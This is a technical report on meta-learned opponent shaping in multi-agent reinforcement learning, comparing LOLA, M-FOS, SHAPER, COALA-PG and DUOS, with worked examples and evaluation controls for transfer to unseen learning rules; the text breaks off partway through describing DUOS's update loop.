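# How meta-learned opponent shapers perform against learning rules they were not trained on

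## Shapers, learners and the game played across episodes

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its behaviour to what the others are currently doing. A shaper also considers what the other agent, its co-player, will learn from that behaviour. The co-player is called an "opponent" by convention, but shaping can steer it into cooperating as well as into being exploited.

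*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work with LOLA, an algorithm that calculates the co-player's next learning step and how to influence it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a shaper that learns by trial and error instead. It plays through many complete learning histories of simulated co-players and reinforces whatever earned the most over a whole history. Shapers trained this way are called "meta-learned". They usually train against one simple kind of learner, and it is far from obvious how they will behave against another.

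### The games

Most of the evidence comes from very small games in which two players each choose one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. The games are called "iterated" because the same pair plays repeatedly with the same table.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Foerster and colleagues pay each player −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes these numbers as years in prison. Equivalently, each player starts at −2, loses 1 if it cooperates, and gains 2 if the other cooperates. Defecting is therefore better by 1 in any single round, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each end up 1 worse off than two cooperators. Repeating the game lets players respond to past moves. Tit-for-tat, the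 best-known strategy that does this, cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, and they form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies is a purely adversarial game in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability and average 0. If a shaper averages more than that, its co-player loses the same amount.

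In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and choose to swerve or go straight. Lu and colleagues give both players 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. In the Stag Hunt that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, two players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but if one hunts hare instead, that player gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Neither player gains by deserting a partner who is sure to hunt stag, but it is hard to be sure of a partner because hare is the safe choice, as Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

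Coin Game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two players who collect every coin they can reach therefore average 0 points.

Papers use different payoff scales, so a score means little unless the reader knows which scale was used. Three are common for the prisoner's dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) uses the original payoffs. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) sets mutual defection at zero. Lee and colleagues use the traditional tournament scale, on which mutual defection scores 1.

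| Scale used by | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The top two rows differ by a constant 2, so scores convert exactly between them. No exact conversion exists for the bottom row. Doubling the top row and adding 5 gives every payoff in the bottom row except the lone cooperator's, which is 0 instead of −1, so being exploited hurts somewhat less on that scale.

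The payoffs in Chicken differ far more. Lee and colleagues give both drivers 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Against a driver who is certain to go straight, a driver who also goes straight therefore scores 1 point less than one who swerves. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs the difference is 99 points, which makes it close to a different game. Coin Game scores are easy to misread across papers because Lu and colleagues add up points over a co-player's whole lifetime, while Khan and colleagues report them per episode and Lee and colleagues per step.

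### The naive learner

Nearly all meta-learned shapers train against the naive learner. In the matrix games its policy is just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. After each episode it takes one step uphill on its own payoff:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of its own payoff

or, writing $\phi$ for its parameters, $\psi$ for the co-player's, $V$ for its own expected payoff and $\alpha$ for the step size,

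$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \alpha \, \nabla_{\phi} V(\phi_t, \psi_t).$$

The learner is naive because it treats $\psi_t$ as a constant. It improves against the current co-player as if that co-player would never change and as if its own behaviour had no effect on what the co-player learns. A naive learner can still use a sophisticated algorithm. In Coin Game, where nobody can write the payoff as a formula, Lu and colleagues' naive learner is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that estimates the gradient from sampled play and limits how far each update moves the policy.

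Step sizes need the same care as payoffs, because learners with the same $\alpha$ in two papers can learn at very different speeds. Lee and colleagues point out that when each round counts for 0.96 of the one before, a step size of 1 on the total discounted payoff equals a step size of 25 on the per-round average.

Why do two naive learners usually end up defecting? Suppose first that both ignore the past and cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. On the original scale the first player earns

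$$-2 - p + 2q$$

per round. The slope in $p$ is −1 everywhere, so every update lowers $p$, and by symmetry the other player's updates lower $q$. Each player loses 2 for every unit by which the other's cooperation falls, but that loss appears in neither gradient, because each treats the other's probability as fixed. They slide together to −2.

Memory can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if the co-player responds strongly to the learner's last move. Let the co-player cooperate with probability $a$ after the learner has cooperated and $b$ after it has defected. For each unit of extra cooperation, the learner loses 1 now and gains $2\gamma(a-b)$ in the next round, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.96$, cooperating is worthwhile only if $a - b$ is above roughly 0.52. Lu and colleagues start their policies at random, with probabilities clustered around one half, so few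 co-players are that responsive at the start. If the co-player then drifts towards defecting after every outcome, $a$ and $b$ both approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' study averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of mutual defection. Khan and colleagues got −2.0 for each player with PPO learners and finite episodes. When Garcia Segura and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune two copies of a small language model, the payoff settled at 1, the value of mutual defection on their scale. Mutual defection is usual but not inevitable, since the repeated game also has cooperative equilibria, but Meulemans and colleagues describe these as notoriously hard to reach by self-interested payoff maximisation.

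### LOLA: shaping by calculation

A LOLA agent puts back what the naive gradient leaves out. It asks how it would fare after the co-player has taken one more naive step, and improves that quantity instead. With $\theta^1$ for its own parameters, $\theta^2$ for the co-player's, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ for their payoffs, the objective is

$$V^1(\theta^1,\; \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

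The important thing is that $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$: what the co-player learns depends on how the LOLA agent plays. Differentiating through that dependence, to first order, adds a second term to the naive update:

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the agent's own step size. The first factor of the new term measures how much the agent would gain if the co-player changed, and the second measures how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the co-player learns.

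The simple case from before shows the term at work. Now let the LOLA agent be the player with response probabilities $a$ and $b$, and let its co-player cooperate with probability $q$ regardless of history. Cooperation costs the LOLA agent, so the naive part of its gradient pushes both $a$ and $b$ down. But a higher $a$ makes cooperation more rewarding for the co-player, whose own slope is $-1 + 2\gamma(a-b)$, and each extra unit of the co-player's cooperation is worth $2 - \gamma(a-b)$ to the LOLA agent. Leaving out the common factor $\delta$, the total push on $a$ is

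$$-\gamma q + 2\gamma\eta\,\bigl(2 - \gamma(a-b)\bigr).$$

This is positive if $\eta$ is big enough; starting from $a = b$, it has to exceed $q/4$. The push on $b$ is negative either way. So the agent learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which is tit-for-tat in outline. (If neither player could respond to the past, the new term would be exactly zero on this payoff scale, since the agent's behaviour would have no effect on the direction of the co-player's learning.)

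In Foerster and colleagues' experiments on the full game, 81% of play between two exact LOLA agents was consistent with tit-for-tat, compared with about 21% for two naive learners. The LOLA pair averaged a payoff of −1.06 per round.

The result depends on knowing the form of the step and $\eta$, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) identify as the co-player's learning rate in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In the example above, a wrong value of $\eta$ makes the shaper misjudge how much reciprocity is worth, and a low enough value removes the incentive to reward cooperation at all. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes gradient-based shapers in general as differentiating through an assumed map from the co-player's present state to its next one; in LOLA, the state is the co-player's parameters and the map is a naive step.

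LOLA also needs the co-player's payoffs and either the co-player's parameters or an estimate of them fitted to its moves. Its model of the co-player is inaccurate when both agents use LOLA, because each models the other as a naive learner.

The number of steps the agent looks ahead also matters. Meulemans and colleagues ran a version of LOLA that simulates several naive learning steps by the co-player. Two such agents cooperated when they simulated few steps, but when they simulated many, each tried to extort the other and both scored badly. An extorter plays so that its co-player does best by cooperating, while the extorter takes the larger share. The game and payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the simulated co-player.

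### M-FOS: shaping by practice

Lu and colleagues avoid the derivative by moving up a level. They treat the co-player's whole learning history as one long game, the meta-game, in which a single step is a complete episode of the underlying game. Its parts are these:

- The state is the pair of policies that the two agents used in the last episode.
- The action is the shaper's policy for the next episode.
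- The reward is what the shaper earns in that episode, summed over its rounds.
- The co-player's learning moves the game from one state to the next.

What M-FOS learns is a meta-policy, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that takes in what the shaper observes and puts out the shaper's next policy. In the matrix games it sees both players' policies in full and outputs five probabilities. A Coin Game policy is far too large for that, so there the meta-policy reads the record of the last episode and outputs a short vector that conditions a second network, which does the playing. (Later shapers merge the two networks into one with a longer memory.)

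M-FOS maximizes reward over a lifetime, a sequence of episodes in which one co-player learns from scratch, so it can accept less reward early to get more later. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. It averaged −0.51 per round, better than the reward for mutual cooperation. A LOLA agent that looks one step ahead cannot plan this strategy.

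The training loop has eleven lines:

1. Set the meta-parameters $\theta$ to their starting values. This happens once.
2. Open the outer loop. Each pass through it is one lifetime.
3. Give both agents fresh starting policies. In the matrix games these are random.
4. Open the inner loop, which runs once per episode. A lifetime has 100 episodes in the matrix games and 16 in Coin Game.
5. Reset the underlying game. The agents' policies carry over; only the game starts again.
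6. Play the episode with the two current policies and record what happens. In the matrix games Lu and colleagues skip the sampling and calculate the expected payoffs exactly.
7. Update the co-player with its own learning algorithm. For a naive learner this is the gradient step given earlier.
8. Let the meta-policy choose the shaper's policy for the next episode.
9. Go back to line 4 until the lifetime is over.
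10. Change $\theta$ so as to raise the shaper's total reward per lifetime.
11. Go back to line 2 and start again with a new pair of agents.

Learning happens at two levels. During a lifetime, the co-player's parameters and the shaper's policy both change, but $\theta$ stays fixed; the shaper adapts because its meta-policy responds to changing observations. Only line 10 changes the meta-policy. For this step, Lu and colleagues use either PPO or a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variants of $\theta$ and keeps the best. Both methods need only the rewards from the lifetimes played, not a derivative of the co-player's update.

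M-FOS is "model-free" in the sense that it has no equation for how the co-player's policy will change. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes this as black-box access to the co-player, in contrast to the white-box access that LOLA requires. In the matrix games, however, M-FOS does observe the co-player's current policy directly.

Line 7 still has to run a specific learning rule, however. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with naive learners, it ran the gradient step with a step size of 1. The learning rule stayed the same across lifetimes, though the starting policies varied. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS for their own comparison, they used 1,024 updates of $\theta$ with 4,096 lifetimes each, or about 4.2 million lifetimes against a single rule. M-FOS's success against LOLA also came from training with LOLA in line 7. Khan and colleagues' algorithm explicitly samples each co-player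 from a distribution at the start of a lifetime, but in all of their experiments the co-player was again a naive learner.

Meulemans and colleagues state that the meta-game is an ordinary single-agent learning problem provided that the co-players' learning algorithms stay constant, and the whole construction depends on this condition. LOLA's assumption about the co-player is explicit in its algebra, so anyone who thinks $\eta$ is wrong can change it. M-FOS makes the same sort of assumption through its training distribution, which is the set of co-players that line 7 runs and how often each comes up. Training spreads the effects of that choice through the network's weights, so correcting it means training again. The objective in line 10 averages only over the co-players in the distribution, so it does not determine how the finished meta-policy will treat any other learner.

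## What counts as an unseen learning rule, and how transfer is measured

A co-player brings two things to a lifetime: a starting policy $\phi_0$ and a learning rule $U$, which turns its current policy and the latest episode into its next policy. Let the lifetime last $T$ episodes, and let $\psi_t$ be the policy that a shaper with meta-parameters $\theta$ plays in episode $t$. With $V_S$ for the shaper's payoff in one episode, its total reward is

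$$R(\theta;\,\phi_0,U,T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}V_S(\psi_t,\phi_t),\qquad \phi_{t+1}=U(\phi_t,\psi_t).$$

(A learner with a memory of its own carries that forward too.) Meta-training searches for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(\phi_0,U,T)\sim\rho}\bigl[R(\theta;\,\phi_0,U,T)\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ is the training distribution. The question is how large $R$ will be against a rule $U'$ that has no probability under $\rho$. Because $J$ leaves $U'$ out, two shapers can have the same $J$ and do very differently against $U'$.

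In most published work, $\rho$ is much narrower than this notation allows. Lu et al. and Khan et al. vary the starting policies but keep $U$ fixed within a training run. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster et al., 2022) does the same for a simpler shaper, which holds a single policy for the learner's whole lifetime. The learners start from random policies and all take gradient steps of the same size within each game.

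Lee and colleagues used a wider mixture to train their own shaper, DUOS. DUOS is a learned update rule, implemented as a network that reads each finished episode and adjusts the shaper's policy. The network is frozen after meta-training. The first stage of training put 40% of the weight on copies of DUOS, 40% on naive learners, 10% on co-players that almost always cooperate, and 10% on co-players that almost always defect.

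For a numerical setting such as step size, "unseen" should mean outside the training range. In a later stage, Lee and colleagues drew the naive learner's step size from between 1 and 10. A learner with step size 5 counts as seen even if that exact value never came up, but the learner in their tournament, at 25 on the same scale, counts as unseen. A shaper may still do poorly against a learner inside the training distribution, because $J$ is an average. It can lose $x$ points against a co-player with weight 0.1 and still raise $J$ if it gains more than $x/9$ points on average against the rest.

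### How a co-player can differ

- Initial policy: the learner may start out more cooperative or more hostile than the shaper's training partners did.
- Step size: a fast learner leaves the shaper less time to profit from a mistake, and a slow one takes longer to bring round.
- Lifetime length: early sacrifices only pay if the lifetime is long enough to recoup them. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on lifetimes of 100 episodes and scored it on 50. A co-player can also stop learning partway, as Khan and colleagues arranged in one test by freezing it after two episodes.
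- Algorithm: the learner may jump straight to its best response instead of taking gradient steps. Balaguer and colleagues replaced their gradient learners with people. The co-players of Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, adapt within a single episode without any change to their network's weights, so a shaper that only expects changes between episodes has the wrong timescale.
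- Architecture: the learner may store its policy as five numbers or in a recurrent neural network.
- Being a shaper itself: the co-player may be trying to influence what the first shaper does next.

Architecture looks like an implementation detail, but it changes how fast behaviour moves. Take two learners with the same step size $\alpha$ whose payoff has the same slope $dV/dp$ in the probability $p$ of cooperating. If a learner stores $p$ directly, one update changes it by $\alpha\,dV/dp$. If it stores $\phi$ and computes $p=\sigma(\phi)=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, the change in $p$ is about

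$$\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\frac{dV}{dp}.$$

That is a sixteenth as much at $p=0.5$ and less than a hundredth as much at $p=0.9$. So changing the architecture acts like changing the step size by an amount that depends on the learner's current policy.

Changing the co-player can also affect what the shaper observes. In matrix games, M-FOS reads a table of the co-player's five probabilities, but a recurrent network has no such table. Lee and colleagues gave M-FOS an approximate one in those cases, so a poor score could result from the approximation as well as the unfamiliar learner.

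If the opponent is another shaper, whether its learning rule is fixed depends on whether its meta-training has finished. Once it has, the opponent's meta-parameters are fixed, so it adapts during a lifetime by a fixed, though probably complicated, rule. Until then, its rule changes from one lifetime to the next, which breaks the condition Meulemans and colleagues give for treating the meta-game as a single-agent problem.

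Transfer to a new game is separate from transfer to a new learning rule. Lee and colleagues take a version of DUOS trained on the prisoner's dilemma and enter it in Chicken, where the payoffs differ from those in training, whether or not the co-players do.

### Why new random starts are a weak test

The usual evaluation freezes the shaper and pairs it with newly initialised copies of the learner it trained on. Khan and colleagues do this with 20 random co-players in the matrix games. If the initial policies come from the training distribution and nothing else changes, the expected score is $J(\theta)$, which training has already maximised. The test is useful for detecting a shaper that has memorised particular starting policies, but such memorisation is unlikely when a policy has five parameters and training covers millions of lifetimes.

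The test is also too easy because a shaper could pass it by learning a fixed timetable, such as rewarding cooperation for 30 episodes and then defecting, without using anything it observes. The timetable works from most starting points if every learner changes at about the same speed. With half the step size, the learner would change more slowly and the shaper would defect too early.

Initial policies from outside the training distribution, particularly extreme ones, make a better test. A learner that stores $\phi$ has a gradient proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. A learner that starts out almost always choosing the same action therefore behaves at first like a much slower learner.

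### A worked example in matching pennies

A shaper's perfect score against the learner it trained with does not always determine how it will behave against another learner. The following example is this report's own arithmetic, not a published experiment. In each episode, the shaper and learner play one round of matching pennies, and the learner wins if the coins match. The learner plays heads with probability $p=\sigma(\phi)$, starting at $\phi=0$, so $p=0.5$. The shaper chooses between two four-episode schedules, HHTT and HTHT.

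When the shaper plays heads, the learner's expected payoff is $2p-1$ and the shaper's is $1-2p$. When the shaper plays tails, the signs swap. Since $dp/d\phi=p(1-p)$, the gradient learner updates by

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + 2\alpha\,p(1-p)\ \text{ after heads},\qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - 2\alpha\,p(1-p)\ \text{ after tails}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, playing HHTT earns the shaper a total of 0.483. In episode 1 the shaper plays heads and earns 0, and the update adds $2\times0.25=0.5$ to $\phi$, which raises $p$ to 0.622. In episode 2 it plays heads again and loses 0.245, while $\phi$ rises by 0.470 to 0.970. This raises $p$ to 0.725, so the shaper earns 0.450 by switching to tails in episode 3. That update lowers $\phi$ by 0.399 to 0.571, and the shaper earns another 0.278 by playing tails in episode 4.

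The table gives every episode for both schedules. Each cell shows $\phi$, $p$ and the shaper's expected payoff, in that order, rounded to three places. The last two rows are for a learner that has no $\phi$. It ignores gradients and plays the best response to the shaper's previous move, which is to copy it.

| Learner and schedule | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
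| Gradient, α = 1, HHTT | 0; 0.500; 0 | 0.500; 0.622; −0.245 | 0.970; 0.725; +0.450 | 0.571; 0.639; +0.278 | +0.483 |
| Gradient, α = 1, HTHT | 0; 0.500; 0 | 0.500; 0.622; +0.245 | 0.030; 0.507; −0.015 | 0.530; 0.629; +0.259 | +0.489 |
| Gradient, α = 0.25, HHTT | 0; 0.500; 0 | 0.125; 0.531; −0.062 | 0.250; 0.562; +0.124 | 0.126; 0.532; +0.063 | +0.125 |
| Gradient, α = 0.25, HTHT | 0; 0.500; 0 | 0.125; 0.531; +0.062 | 0.000; 0.500; −0.000 | 0.125; 0.531; +0.063 | +0.125 |
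| Best response, HHTT | 0.5; 0 | 1; −1 | 1; +1 | 0; −1 | −1 |
| Best response, HTHT | 0.5; 0 | 1; +1 | 0; +1 | 1; +1 | +3 |

The two schedules are nearly tied against gradient learners. Against the best responder, one loses 1 and the other wins 3, the most any schedule can win.

The tie is no accident. Write $s_t=+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. For small $\alpha$, each update adds about $\alpha s_t/2$ to $\phi$, and each episode pays the shaper about $-s_t\phi/2$. Adding these up gives

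$$-\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{i<j}s_i s_j,$$

which depends on how many heads and tails the shaper plays but not on their order. Two of each gives $\alpha/2$. Against the best responder only the order matters: the shaper gains 1 whenever it switches and loses 1 whenever it repeats itself.

HTHT does have an advantage at step size 1, of about 0.005 per lifetime. A training run with exact expected payoffs, such as Lu and colleagues use in the matrix games, could detect it. With sampled wins and losses, the difference would reach two standard errors only after roughly a million lifetimes of each schedule. An advantage that small doesn't indicate which schedule does better against other learners. For example, against a co-player that expects the shaper to switch every time and responds to that, HTHT loses 3 and HHTT wins 1.

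A wider range of step sizes would not help much. At step size 3, the totals are 0.95 for HHTT and 1.10 for HTHT. At 25, both are 1.00, because the first update makes the learner so certain of heads that its gradient almost vanishes and it barely changes afterward. Increasing the step size does not turn a gradient learner of this form into the best responder. Training on gradient learners, even at many speeds, therefore does not determine what the shaper will do against a best responder.

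Real shapers have many more options than two fixed schedules, but the same problem applies to them, because their advantage can depend on how the co-player learns. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS beats a naive learner in matching pennies by driving the learner's policy around in a cycle. They attribute part of its success in the prisoner's dilemma to the learner's failure to reach its best response in a single update.

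### Reward, margin and behaviour

The shaper's own reward is the obvious score, since training maximises it. Its margin, which is its reward minus the co-player's, can rank results in the opposite order. In the prisoner's dilemma on Lee and colleagues' scale, a shaper that beats its co-player by 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. DUOS had the highest mean reward in their tournament for this game but lost six of its eight head-to-head pairings.

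Reward and margin conflict more sharply in Chicken. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of DUOS against M-FOS, which tends to go straight. On their scale, a player earns 1 for giving way and 0 for crashing. The version trained on Chicken gives way, earning 0.98 per round and finishing 2.89 behind M-FOS. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma refuses to give way and mostly crashes, so it earns 0.11 but finishes 0.20 behind. The first version therefore did better by reward, and the second by margin.

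Tournament rank is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how much the other entrants earn. The version trained on Chicken had a higher average score across the whole field than the other version (2.11 against 1.81), but it ranked third of six while the other version ranked first. It gave way, which raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31.

A claim of shaping needs a direct measure of behaviour as well as reward or margin, because neither of those establishes that shaping took place. Such measures include the co-player's cooperation rate at the start and end of its lifetime or, in Coin Game, the share of coins it takes in its own colour. Khan and colleagues found that a competent agent in this game could collect the coins before a beginner reached them, so it scored well but blocked the co-player's learning instead of steering it. They responded by changing how players view the grid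 and checking how many coins the learner picked up.

More cooperation does not mean that the co-player is better off, either. In the last episode against DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. Over its lifetime it averaged 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. For this reason it is worth reporting the two players' rewards separately, and not only the difference between them. (Exploitability, which some papers add, concerns co-players built to beat the shaper, not merely unfamiliar ones.)

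### Controls

A low score against an unseen learner could mean that the shaper's skill did not transfer, or that the learner is hard for anyone to shape. The way to find out is to train a second shaper directly on the test learner, with the same method and budget. If $\theta_\rho$ is the original shaper and $\theta_{U'}$ the one trained on the test rule, the loss from transfer is

$$R(\theta_{U'};\,\phi_0,U',T)-R(\theta_\rho;\,\phi_0,U',T),$$

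averaged over starting policies.

Lu and colleagues report one of the two scores needed for this comparison. They built a co-player that sees the shaper's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards a best response to it before playing. An M-FOS trained on this co-player averaged −0.71 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with −0.51 for an M-FOS trained and tested on the naive learner. The −0.71 score measures how well the method works after retraining, not how well it transfers, but it can serve as a baseline for transfer. If the M-FOS trained on naive learners also earned −0.71 against this co-player, there would be no measured loss from transfer, even though its score had fallen from −0.51. The baseline is not necessarily the best achievable score, because the retrained M-FOS may not have learned the best possible policy.

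The next control tests whether a fixed strategy would have had the same effect. Lee and colleagues took DUOS's final policy from each lifetime and played it unchanged from the first episode against the same naive learner, which started from the same policy as before. In the last episode, cooperation fell from 92.9% to 14.1%, and DUOS's reward fell from 4.39 to 1.37 per round. This is strong evidence that the final policy alone did not produce the cooperation.

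This does not rule out that some other fixed policy could have made the learner cooperative. DUOS plays its final policy after the learner has become cooperative, so that policy was probably a poor choice for making it cooperate in the first place. A tougher comparison is the best fixed policy available, which the method of Balaguer and colleagues searches for. Khan and colleagues trained such an agent against naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma it averaged −1.0 per round and its co-player −1.3, far better for both than mutual defection at −2. In matching pennies it earned 0, as expected, since a learner can match any fixed lean towards heads or tails. A fixed policy is therefore a serious alternative explanation for a shaper's success in the prisoner's dilemma, but hardly one in matching pennies.

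The remaining control puts a naive learner in the shaper's place. Khan and colleagues do this in two ways. In one, two naive learners start from scratch together, which shows what happens without a shaper. In the other, they fully train one naive learner, freeze it and let a beginner learn against it, to test whether experience alone explains the shaper's score. It does not in Coin Game, where the experienced naive learner scored 0.70 per episode and the shaper scored 4.63.

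Lee and colleagues ran into the problem that this control guards against. To verify that Reciprocator, an existing method for encouraging cooperation, was working in Coin Game, they required its co-player to take coins of its own colour at least 52% of the time. The figure was 61.7%, which passed. But one of two control runs with only naive learners also passed, at 53.1%, so they recorded the check as uninformative.

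A claim about transfer requires running all of these controls against the unseen learner, because a frozen policy that fails against a slow gradient learner may work well against a fast one.

Even the full set does not show whether a shaper responds to its co-player or follows a fixed schedule. The HTHT schedule would pass the frozen-policy control because it gains by changing its move every episode, but it ignores what the learner does. One could test for this by recording the sequence of policies that a shaper plays against one learner and replaying it against another. A shaper that responds to its co-player should do better against the second learner live than its recording does.

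## How a shaper works out the way its co-player learns

Once meta-training ends, a shaper's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. It can still treat a fast learner differently from a slow one, but only if the difference shows up in something it observes and that information is still available when it acts. Let $o_t$ be what the shaper observes in episode $t$ and $m_t$ its memory. Then

$$m_{t+1}=g_\theta(m_t,o_t),\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\pi_\theta(m_{t+1}),$$

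and neither $g_\theta$ nor $\pi_\theta$ ever changes. (Some shapers update their memory every round instead of every episode, which makes no difference to the argument.) So two co-players that produce the same observations get the same treatment, even if they would respond to it in opposite ways.

The Good Shepherd is the limiting case, because it holds one policy for the learner's whole lifetime. Balaguer and colleagues find the policy's five probabilities of cooperating either by differentiating the total reward through all 50 of the learner's updates, or by testing 256 slightly perturbed copies and moving towards the ones that earned more. The finished policy can reward or punish the co-player's last move, which is often enough to influence what the co-player learns, but it cannot adjust to a particular co-player.

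### Reading the co-player's policy

In matrix games, M-FOS gets far more information. After each episode it receives both players' policy tables, ten probabilities in all. Lu and colleagues feed these to a network with no memory, because every opponent they tested computes its update from the current pair of policies alone.

This is correct as long as the learning rule is the same in every lifetime. If the rule varies, a full description has to include it, and the tables don't. Take the matching-pennies learner from the worked example, which plays heads with probability $p=\sigma(\phi)$ and adds $2\alpha\,p(1-p)$ to $\phi$ after the shaper plays heads. Suppose M-FOS observes that $p$ was 0.622 and that it played heads. In the next episode, the learner will play heads with probability 0.725 if its step size $\alpha$ is 1, but 0.650 if $\alpha$ is 0.25. The tables are identical in both cases,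 so M-FOS has to respond identically.

With one more table, the shaper could calculate the learner's speed, $\alpha$, exactly by dividing the change in $\phi$ between two successive tables by $2p(1-p)$. For this family of learners, a shaper that reads tables therefore needs to store only one extra episode. That would not be enough for a learner with a memory of its own, such as one that averages its recent gradients.

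### History and context

A shaper usually cannot see its co-player's policy, so it has to infer the policy from the co-player's moves. Khan and colleagues distinguish between *history*, the record of the current episode so far, and *context*, the record of the lifetime so far. History shows how the co-player is playing now, while context also shows how its play has changed from one update to the next, which is the main evidence about its learning rule.

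The Coin Game version of M-FOS splits this work between two recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers (the hidden state) from step to step. The meta-policy supplies context through its vector, which stays fixed during an episode. The network that plays the game keeps only the history of the current episode, because its hidden state resets after each episode.

Khan and colleagues merge the two into a single recurrent network called SHAPER. It chooses moves directly, and its hidden state changes after every round, carries over between episodes and resets only when a new lifetime begins. SHAPER can therefore change its behaviour during an episode, which the fixed vector in M-FOS does not allow. In the matrix games it has 1,104 parameters, while their version of M-FOS has 5,360.

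A shaper needs more context when the record is noisier. Lee and colleagues built a history-based form of M-FOS for matrix games, M-FOS-H, which reads its own table and the moves of the last 20-round episode and then resets its memory. The first round has no predecessor, so only 19 rounds show how the co-player responds to the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the outcomes are equally common, each comes up about five times, and an estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.23. The difference between estimates from two successive episodes has a standard error of 0.32, which is far too large to measure the speed of a learner that moves by 0.05 per episode. Fitting a line through eleven episodes reduces the standard error of the estimated speed to about 0.02 per episode, but M-FOS-H does not remember eleven episodes.

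M-FOS-H does worse than M-FOS, the version that reads tables. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS-H averaged 3.13 per round against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS averaged 3.88 against the same learner. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the missing table may not account for the whole difference.

A shaper may also observe only a small part of the experience that determines its co-player's update. The co-player usually averages its gradient over many games played in parallel, while each copy of the shaper observes only its own game. Khan and colleagues tried blending each copy's hidden state with the average over all copies. This helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but did not noticeably improve SHAPER.

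Meulemans and colleagues leave each copy with its own record and change the training instead. Like SHAPER, their agent is a single recurrent network whose memory spans many episodes. They train it with COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). If the learner averages over $B$ games, one action in one game shifts the learner's update by only about $1/B$. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later rewards in all $B$ games and adds up these small effects across the batch.

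In the prisoner's dilemma, the COALA-PG agent first reduced the naive learner's rate of defection, then exploited the learner towards the end of the lifetime. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with M-FOS's gradient, which in their analysis gives the current episode too much weight, it defected from the start. This agent had an equally long memory but had not learned to use it for shaping.

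They also trained COALA-PG agents in mixed groups of naive learners and other shapers, without telling an agent which kind it was facing. The agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, so they must have picked up the difference from the history of play. This is the most direct evidence that a shaper can use context to identify its co-player, although both kinds of co-player were in its training distribution. The evidence is also fragile, because Lee and colleagues, who had to reconstruct the method without released code, reproduced the result against naive learners alone but not the mixed-group result.

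### How DUOS updates its policy

DUOS, the learned update rule of Lee and colleagues, uses memory differently. SHAPER and COALA-PG agents keep everything they have learned about a co-player in the hidden state of the network that plays. In DUOS, the rule is separate from the network that plays, which starts each lifetime with a fresh random policy. The loop in a matrix game runs as follows:

1. DUOS plays 20 rounds with its current policy.
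2. For each of the five states (the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the round before), it computes nine numbers. Five of them simply identify the state. The others are the share of rounds spent there, an estimate of how often the co-player chose the first action there, DUOS's own probability of choosing it, and DUOS's average reward in that state.
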